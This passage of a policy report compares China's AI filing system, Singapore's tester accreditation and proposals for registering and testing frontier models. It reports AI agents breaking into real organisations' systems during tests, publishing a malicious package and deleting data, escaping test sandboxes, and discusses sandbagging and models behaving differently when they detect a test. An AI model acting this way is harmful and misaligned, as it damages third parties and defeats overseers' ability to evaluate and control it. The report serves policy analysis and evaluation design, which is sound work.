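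It launched slightly late, on 14 October. Chee named PwC Singapore, Resaro, Vulcan, AIDX Tech and Knovel Engineering as the first batch. All five had been testers in the pilot, and together they worked on 18 of the 30 applications the foundation counted in May. The foundation had also named Asenion as an interested firm. It is not in the first batch, but that may only be because its application was not finished.

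AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which describes the scheme as planned before the launch, lists what a firm has to show:

| Area | What the foundation assesses |
|---|---|
| Technical | Whether the firm can do the specific tests it claims to offer, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit |
| Good standing | A relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore |
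| Finances | Whether the firm can stay in business |
| Operations | Whether it has the staff and capacity to do the work |
| Business scope | Whether what it says it does matches what it can do |

Applicants must sell testing as a service, so a company that offers only testing software does not qualify. The foundation charges no fee and introduces accredited firms to possible customers. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm must reapply and meet any updated criteria.

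Accreditation covers only particular kinds of testing. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, and he urged more experienced firms to apply. Accreditation also does not certify the systems that the firm tests. The foundation warns customers that a test covers an agreed set of risks at one moment and leaves out later updates. If a supplier changes the underlying model a month after the test, the customer would need at least part of the test repeated.

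### How many have taken part

IMDA and the foundation publish a few figures:

| Measure | Official figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Member organisations of the foundation | 200 | May 2025 |
| Applications tested by outside firms | 30 | May 2026 |
| Case studies from those tests | 17 from the pilot, 13 from the sandbox | May 2026 |
| Accredited testing firms | 5 | October 2026 |
| Companies that have run the AI Verify toolkit | None published | |
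| Companies that have used Moonshot or the Starter Kit | None published | |

Organisations can join the AI Verify Foundation without testing anything, so membership is a poor measure of how widely the toolkit is used. Counts of "systems assessed" under AI Verify circulate online without a source and are unreliable.

The best evidence of use is therefore the 30 applications, or about two a month since the pilot began. China's lists had about 2,200 generative AI services by the end of October 2026. Companies in China have to file, so the comparison is partly unfair to Singapore, but it still shows how small this voluntary scheme is, with each test taking an outside firm several weeks. Nobody has published how many Singaporean companies use generative AI with customers, so the share that the 30 represent cannot be calculated. As with AI Verify, the volunteers are unlikely to be typical.

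### Who pays the tester

The foundation reported how many hours the pilot's pairs worked but not who paid for that work. In the ordinary market, the company that owns the application hires the tester. It also usually helps choose which risks the tester examines, as the deployers did in the pilot, and decides whether anyone else sees the results. A testing firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient or to agree to a narrow test that the application will pass, which is why Guha and colleagues' warning about rubber-stamp audits is relevant. In China, the authorities test the chatbot themselves or choose the tester, so the company does not pick its own examiner, although it may pay for evaluations beforehand.

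The published criteria do not support the claim by Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, made in May 2026, that accreditation would let testers prove that "there is independence". None of the five areas in the table covers a firm's independence from its clients. When the programme launched, AI Verify Foundation stated that the first firms had shown technical competence, operational readiness, financial sustainability and good standing, and Chee reported much the same list. The pilot barred organisations from testing applications they had built or deployed, but that rule does not address a tester's wish to keep a client.

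Some of the criteria may help indirectly. A financially sound firm can better afford to lose a customer over a bad report. The foundation also expects accredited firms to support their findings with clear evidence, which makes it harder to leave an unfavorable result out of the report to the client.

The United Kingdom has considered a more direct approach. Under one model in its plans for the AI assurance industry, the national accreditation service would check that firms are impartial as well as competent and consistent, according to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, an article from ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. The main drawback was that the technical standards needed for these checks were not ready.

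The foundation charges no fee for accreditation, which avoids making it dependent on money from the firms it judges. But it has other interests in the outcome. It wants the testing market to grow, finds customers for accredited firms, and has one of the first five, Resaro, among its premier members. There is no sign that these interests affected any decision. Singapore also has a separate accreditation body, the Singapore Accreditation Council, which in February 2025 opened a programme for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how organisations manage AI (Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025)). The council could take over the testers' programme if the foundation's roles began to conflict.

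Company auditors are also paid by the businesses they examine, and many countries limit what else auditors may sell to a client and how long they may serve it. The foundation could add similar conditions when the first accreditations come up for renewal in October 2027. It could also assign testers to companies itself, as it did for some pairs in the pilot. Requiring accredited firms to publish a short summary of every completed test would probably do more than either, but it might drive away companies that now volunteer because they can keep a poor result private.

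## Could registration work for frontier models?

Companies in China do file when the law and app stores push them to. But the duty to file starts with a public launch, and a frontier model can do harm before it is launched, or even if it never is.

### One model from training to its first update

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue finishes training a model on 1 March, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its staff begin using the model in their own research that week, and outside specialists test it in April. The developer opens an API on 1 June, launches a chatbot on 15 June and releases an improved version in September.

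Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

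New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers will also have to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, which is a basic form of registration.

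| Step | Chinese-style filing | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends | Nothing | Notice that the model exists, due within two weeks of the developer knowing it will pass the threshold | Nothing |
| Staff use the model | Nothing | Nothing further | Confidential summaries of risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months |
| Outsiders test it | Nothing, unless the company has already applied | Nothing at the time, though the Commission can later ask for test results | Nothing, unless a critical safety incident occurs |
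| API opens | Self-assessment, data sources and test accounts, all before launch | Technical documents on request, and a public summary of the training data | Public report on the model |
| Chatbot launches | Another algorithm filing | Nothing new about the model | Nothing new about the model |
| Update ships | Usually nothing | Updated documents | New public report if the modification is substantial |

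The Chinese procedure gives officials access to a model earlier than its trigger suggests. A filing usually takes two to five months, so a developer that applied as soon as training ended would launch between May and August, and officials would have working accounts well before launch. California gets its report on a new model only at launch. But the Chinese officials would mostly be looking for prohibited answers, and the developer's own staff could use the model while the filing was pending.

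Neither state law creates a register of models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Congress could still override the state laws. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But none of the three main bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

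### What a launch trigger missed in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It reported a fourth case in September. In each test, Anthropic had given the model a fictional target and told it to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had also told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

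Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (a version saved during development) also broke into outside systems.

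Anthropic regularly runs these tests before release. The checkpoint and the internal research model were not public products, so a register triggered by public launch would not have listed either. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 would eventually have been listed, but the documents that companies file in China do not cover what went wrong in testing.

California's rules might not have led to a report either, because on the published facts none of the four cases seems to qualify as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. A large developer might mention such a case in its quarterly summary of risks from internal use, but it writes that summary itself.

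The public therefore learned of these incidents because a company chose to disclose them. OpenAI had made a similar disclosure on 21 July, after several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. But when its agents took over a German website in May and used it as a message board, OpenAI officials knew for weeks and kept it quiet, according to a Reuters report cited in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026).

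A duty to report works only if the developer notices the problem. The Opus 4.6 case dates from January, but Anthropic missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the case in August, then searched 481 million transcripts drawn more widely and found nothing else as serious. A registration law could therefore usefully require developers to keep test records and review them on a schedule, as well as report what they find.

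Testing by outsiders carries risks too. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If a model could hack, officials who demand unfiltered accounts, as those in Guangdong do, would need a secure place to use them.

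The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a September letter to the Senate about these events, asking for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". Registration would have given an authority a reason to ask how Anthropic isolated its tests from the internet. It would not have fixed the cause, since Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

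### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Some lawyers think this exclusion puts the tests behind the break-ins outside the law's scope, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). The tests did take place before release, as the exclusion requires.

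The stronger reply under the Act is that developers of models with systemic risk must manage that risk over the model's whole life, which starts with the main training run according to the Commission's 2025 guidelines. This would cover the testing of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, which Anthropic went on to release, but perhaps not a research model that never leaves the company. A weaker reply is that the exclusion does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", and the models being tested reached real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and Anthropic meant to run a simulation.

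An official answer may come soon. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. If the exclusion holds, the EU will get early notice of models headed for sale but may get none of models that developers keep for themselves. The EU's trigger for notification would then be closer to China's than the 10²⁵ threshold suggests.

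### Public use, computing power or capability

China's public-opinion test misses a model that has no public users. A trigger based on computing power would catch it, and a developer can predict how much computing power a training run will take. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

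This developer would pass the EU's threshold on the third day of training and California's after about four weeks. It has to arrange the chips and electricity long before that, so it could register before training starts. An inspector could then compare the registration with the chip and electricity bills.

Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the three bills, a company would become a frontier developer once it had "initiated training" of a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The count would include later substantial modifications, so a company could not avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. The threshold would still miss a smaller model with a dangerous skill.

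A capability trigger avoids that problem. According to the privacy association IAPP, the US executive order of June 2026 directs agencies including the National Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the order, so this trigger is much closer to what worried officials. But nobody can measure a capability until the model exists, and a developer that cannot see the benchmark has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so it could miss a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens.

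Legislators can also base the duty on the company. The July bill would have put developers into higher tiers according to how much they and their affiliates spent on AI development over three years. Such a rule covers every model a big developer makes, including small and internal ones, and the developer cannot avoid it by setting up a subsidiary.

A sensible register would combine these triggers. A developer would report a model when it plans a training run above the threshold, then add test results once the model can be tested. A developer that spends heavily would also have to register its other models. Public use could still trigger rules on consumer products, but it comes too late to be the main trigger for registration.

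### One entry for a family or for each version

Anthropic's follow-up work on the break-ins suggests that a single entry for a whole model family, as in China's lists, can hide large differences between versions. The company built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how well these figures predict real-world behaviour, but an official with one entry for "Mythos" could not tell from it which version a hospital was using.

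Registering each released version separately would not be a great burden. The nine Chinese developers that SemiAnalysis studied released 857 models in a little under six years, or about 1.4 a month each. The CAC already completes about 64 full filings a month, with official testing, so it could surely handle the dozen or so short notices these companies would send each month.

Checkpoints are harder to register because developers save many of them during training, and listing each one would make the useful entries hard to find. Yet one of the four Anthropic cases involved a checkpoint. The register could have one file per model family, with a new line for any version that staff start using widely, outsiders test, or the developer sells. Developers would report serious incidents caused by any version.

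Legislators would also have to define which changes to a model require a new entry in the register. China's wording ("important") and California's ("substantially modified") both leave room for argument. Extra computing power is easy to measure, but a rule based on it alone may miss a new tool, such as access to a bank account, that changes what the model can do without further training. A workable rule would probably cover both extra computing power and new tools.

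### Public and confidential fields

A frontier register would need confidential fields, as China's does, for information such as how a model helped a tester design a pathogen or how a company guards its weights. Its public entries should be more detailed than China's.

A public entry could also include, without harm, the developer's name, the versions in use, a rough figure for training computation, and whether anyone outside the company tested for dangerous capabilities. For each test, it could name the tester and give the date. Readers would then know whether a test had taken place, which they cannot learn from a Chinese filing number.

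The CAC publishes a list of the services it has accepted, but the current American arrangement has no public fields. The administration finalised its framework for covered models in early August and declined to release it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what was still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether participating companies may also share models with other governments.

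Other developers would benefit from knowing quickly that a test environment had leaked, but the victims need time to repair their systems before the incident becomes public. Developers could file a confidential incident report with the register within days, and the register could publish a summary after a fixed period.

### Notice or approval

China's generative AI filing works as a licence for a company's own model. The United States has a similar but voluntary process. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Under it, developers voluntarily give agencies access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release.

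On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. The think tank believes OpenAI had noticed the export controls on Anthropic two weeks earlier.

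The bills in Congress would put such powers into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them, and the table adds the arrangements already in use:

| Scheme | Who tests | What release depends on |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI filing | Provincial and central CAC | Acceptance before public launch |
| US voluntary framework | Federal agencies | Officially nothing |
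| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or external use | Meeting government standards, with a power to block release |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards, but a power to block dangerous models |

Only the SAFE draft would cover the stage at which the Claude incidents happened. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model.

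The argument for requiring approval is that notice alone doesn't let officials stop a release. An official who reads in a register that a model can hack into power stations needs some power to delay its release. The drawbacks are that approval slows releases and gives officials discretion over them.

The way many countries review company mergers would suit frontier models better than either extreme. The companies give notice and wait for a fixed period, then go ahead unless the authority objects in time with written reasons, which a court can review. For AI, the wait could be the 30 days that the US order already uses. Officials could not hold up a release beyond that period by doing nothing, as they can in China.

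### Political misuse of the power to refuse

In May, before the order, Loesel (2026) argued in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that a Chinese-style pre-approval system would let officials block models to extract political concessions. In China, "political uncertainties" with the United States have reportedly already held up Apple's filing.

The Center for American Progress describes how the same thing could happen under the Trump administration's system. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model and deny that status to its Democratic counterpart. They could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. These cases are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence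 that any has happened.

People disagree about the government's motives for acting against Anthropic. The company had been in a dispute with the administration over safeguards on military use of Claude, and the government had tried to label it a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* presents the June withdrawal of its models as an attempt to hurt a company the administration disliked, and calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The Center for American Progress also distrusts the administration's motives, but accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same. Mythos did have unusual hacking abilities, so both security concerns and hostility to the company may have played a part.

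The June events suggest that officials can have this power without a licensing law, because the Commerce Department used export controls it already had. Opponents of licensing sometimes overlook this. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* treats the order as part of a wider habit of governing through broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. On this view, the danger is the lack of rules. A statute with published criteria and a deadline would leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now. The Center for American Progress also wants mandatory disclosure of any restriction, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

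These protections depend on courts that can rule against the government, so they would do little in China. Even in the United States, a court might hesitate to question a classified national security finding, and a company that needs federal contracts might prefer not to sue. A register that requires only notice is safer in this respect, provided the law stops officials from turning it into a licence, as Chinese officials did with the generative AI filing.

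### Small firms, scarce experts and a short list of developers

China's system imposes costs on many companies, including small ones, because its trigger is so broad. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced the original FRONTIER Act with Democrat Lori Trahan, defended spending-based coverage as a way to avoid this. His office said it lets smaller innovators build products without "unnecessary federal red tape".

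A trigger based on computing power or spending would cover very few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts "roughly five frontier labs". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six firms signed the voluntary accord of September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. All of them can afford to register. But a fixed threshold would catch smaller firms as computing power gets cheaper, so the threshold needs something like California's yearly review.

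Regulators' lack of expertise is a more serious objection. The CAC seems to have struggled with this in the registry's early days. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said the US government had hired no experts to prepare for approving models and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that requiring tests before release would be effective only if CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

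With so few developers, this problem is manageable. If six companies each released two significant models a quarter, the centre would test 48 models a year. If each test took 30 days, about four would be under way at any time. This would take skilled and expensive people, but one national team could do it. China has instead spread its testing over 31 provincial-level offices, most of which see few models. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

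A register would help a government keep track of frontier developers as the list changes, even if there were few enough of them to contact directly. The Center for American Progress counts Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the companies developing frontier models, along with DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. If companies had to register when they began training a model, the government would learn of a newcomer before its products were well known. Chinese developers would be hard for an American or European register to reach. Registration could be a condition of selling in those markets, but that would not cover a model that a foreign company used only at home, or one whose weights anyone could download.

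## Could standardised tests work for frontier models?

A register can record that a developer tested a model for dangerous capabilities, but how much officials learn from the entry depends on the test. A common standard could set things like how many runs a tester makes, what the report must include and who is competent to do the work. It could not fix the content of the hardest tests for long. In late 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network the first time British government specialists tested them on it. The specialists had built the network as their hardest test yet.

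### Acceptable answers and dangerous abilities

The tests in China's national standard and Singapore's Moonshot mostly measure whether a model gives acceptable answers, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what the model could do if someone pushed it to do harm. The table compares the Chinese standard with the British network test, Zero Energy.

| | Question bank (GB/T 45654) | Dangerous-capability evaluation (Zero Energy) |
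|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out how often ordinary answers break the rules | Find out whether the model can carry out a cyberattack alone |
| Material | At least 2,000 questions | A working simulation of a company's network |
| Preparation | Staff write questions and marking rules | Specialists spent five months on design, building and security |
| Skill needed | Careful marking, with some legal and political knowledge | Expertise in attacking networks, and in keeping the model away from real ones |
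| Refusals | Often the correct answer | An obstacle, so testers switch safeguards off |
| Reassuring result | At least 90% of sampled answers are clean | The model fails although the testers tried hard to help it succeed |

Refusals explain much of the difference. If a chatbot declines to explain how to break into a bank, it passes the question-bank test, but an evaluator still doesn't know whether it could have given the explanation. Guangdong's unfiltered test accounts would solve only part of this problem, because training can make a model refuse even without a filter.

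Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to decide how much protection a model needs, and these evaluations also have no pass mark in the Chinese sense. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level, and it strengthened its security and safeguards without waiting for proof.

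### The simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. Earlier ranges contained deliberate weaknesses. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the Zero Energy range is meant to test whether a model can find its own way into a company network when the designers have not planted one.

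The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with protections such as a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that looks for attacks on each computer. The model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login details for it. AISI tells it to gain administrator control of the research section and gives no further guidance.

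| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

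Twelve runs are enough here, even though the Chinese test uses a thousand answers. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only a 5% chance of twelve successes in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher. The exact rate hardly matters, because even a model that succeeded in one run out of five would need only about $840 of computing, on average, to get in.

The test conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The simulated company ran everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer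 machines. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same unintended help and still failed, so the comparison between the models is probably sound even though the network was easier to attack than AISI intended.

Results from Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, are more mixed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that include finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the most difficult category, "Elite". Both AISI and Irregular found a large jump between the two models. But a minister would need to know what each test contained, because AISI's headline alone would suggest that GPT-6 Astra could break into almost anything, while Irregular's top category alone would suggest that it had clear limits.

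### How quickly tests wear out

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company, though it finished in only three of ten attempts (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). The later range, Zero Energy, then took five months to make, and the first model strong enough to attempt it seriously solved it.

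Benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Scores this close to the maximum can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. When the testers rebuilt ExploitBench from flaws found in the previous three months, the same model scored 39%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze. The new flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen descriptions of the old ones in training. Either way, a regulator that had written the original ExploitBench into law would now see perfect scores.

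METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a measure that shows the speed of the change. It first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that can be written as:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 27 hours and k is 1, the model would have an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person just under 7 hours.

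*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If a test of long tasks took about eighteen months to come into force, as China's content standard did, the horizon would double five times in the meantime, and models could complete tasks 32 times as long as when drafting began. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026 (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).

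Measurement is also getting more expensive as tasks get longer. An evaluator who timed two experts on each of 50 tasks lasting 27 hours would pay for 2,700 hours of skilled work, about a year and a half of one person's time. METR's January 2026 update used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

These estimates affect the horizon itself much more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% however the human times were treated. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's speed and another's would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from about 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,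 by the statistician William Fithian (2026), adds that the scale is uneven. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, it found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The trend is therefore good evidence that tests will soon be out of date, but a law that applied to every model with a horizon above, say, 40 hours would invite repeated disputes over individual models.

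AI cannot yet take over writing the tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). A year earlier METR had rated every model clearly below the bar, so the shortage of test designers may ease, but for now specialists have to write the hardest tests.

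### When a weak effort hides an ability

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester did not give it a proper chance to show it. The result depends on the model's tools, instructions, number of attempts and time limit. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation".

Test results depend heavily on how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, a model is allowed to use. AISI's February estimate for hacking tasks gave each model 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, 29 times as many. Even the $50 run probably used about 20 million, if cost rose in line with tokens. If AISI had kept its earlier limit, it would very likely have recorded twelve failures and concluded that the network was safe from this model.

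The number of attempts matters too. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 30% of its attempts. If that was its true rate, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had about a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing no success. After ten attempts, the chance would have fallen to about 3%.

Cost is rarely the obstacle to running these tests. According to The Decoder, a run of 100 million tokens on an AISI range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. But adapting the tools to each model takes skill, and AISI acknowledged that it had not done this for the open models it tested, so those models' results may be slightly too low. It also accepts that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering the model could have improved the results on Zero Energy.

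A company that wants a Chinese filing number has every reason to prepare its chatbot thoroughly for the question-bank test. But if a company would have to delay a release because its model proved able to hack, it has a reason to test the model briefly and with poor tools, and an outsider could not easily tell whether a low score came from a half-hearted test or a weak model. One remedy is to publish how the results change with effort. AISI plots the average number of steps each model completes against the tokens it has used. If the line is still rising when the test stops, the model could probably have gone further, and readers should treat the score as a minimum.

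### When a model recognises the test

Models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, for example because the situation is artificially neat. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. A model could also deliberately perform badly in a test of a dangerous skill, which evaluators call "sandbagging". China's latest AI safety framework cites industry reports of models doing this.

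Extra runs and a larger budget don't solve this problem, since the model could hold back every time. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before release in 2025, it used AI to check the model's written reasoning for sandbagging, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also caught many cases of the model cheating at its tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading.

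The checklist was in effect a process check like Singapore's, used to support a technical test. An evaluator might ask, for example, whether the developer had trained the model on similar tests, or in a way that made its written reasoning an unreliable guide to what it was doing. The evaluator depends on the developer for honest answers and access to the reasoning, and a law could require both.

A model can also behave better when it recognises that a situation is real. One of the Claude models that broke into outside systems during Anthropic's tests stopped when it realised that the accounts were real. Reckless behaviour in a simulation may therefore be a poor guide to how a model acts when it knows that people could get hurt.

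Models can recognise a fixed public question bank especially easily, because they may have already seen the questions. This is another reason why testers have to keep changing the content of frontier tests. To be realistic, the tests also need varied details and a believable setting.

### The joint tests by national institutes

Singapore's AI Safety Institute has worked with its foreign counterparts on how to test models consistently. In November 2024 a new network of national institutes held its first joint exercise. The American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest models available to download. The tests covered academic knowledge, whether the model made up answers, and ability in several languages. The teams found that small differences in method could change a model's score.

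The second exercise, which Singapore and Japan reported on in February 2025, tested whether safeguards developed mainly in English also work in other languages. Institutes and agencies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They tested two open-weight models (which anyone can download) in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. More than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered five categories: violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. If the prompts were spread evenly, each language had about 120 per category. That would be enough to reveal a large gap between two languages but not one of a few percentage points.

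The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the graders both varied with the language and the kind of harm. A language model and people who knew the language both graded the replies, and they did not always agree. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are harmful in both English and Telugu, but the automated grader catches 90% of the harmful replies in English and only 60% in Telugu. It will report a rate of 9% in English and 6% in Telugu, so the model will look safer in Telugu only because the grader is weaker there.

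The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, more rigorous testing of the automated grader's instructions, and clearer guidance for human graders. All three would help in any standardised test, including one used within a single multilingual country such as Singapore.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The institutes tested open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They focused more on how to run such tests than on which model did best, because methods for testing agents were still new.

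Agents are harder to grade than chatbots. If an agent fails to transfer stolen money only because it filled in a form wrongly, a grader that looks only at the outcome will count it as safe, although a slightly more capable agent might have succeeded. To tell whether the agent refused or tried and failed, the grader has to read the whole record of what it did, which takes much longer than marking a chatbot's reply.

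### What a standard could hold still

These exercises and Zero Energy suggest that a standard could usefully cover how testers work and what they report. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, a report could have to state:

- which version of the model the testers used, and whether its safeguards were on
- how many runs they made, including those that failed or did not finish
- the tokens, time and tools the model had, and whether more effort was still improving the results
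- any help from people, and any known faults in the test, such as AISI's router
- how an older, well-known model did on the same test
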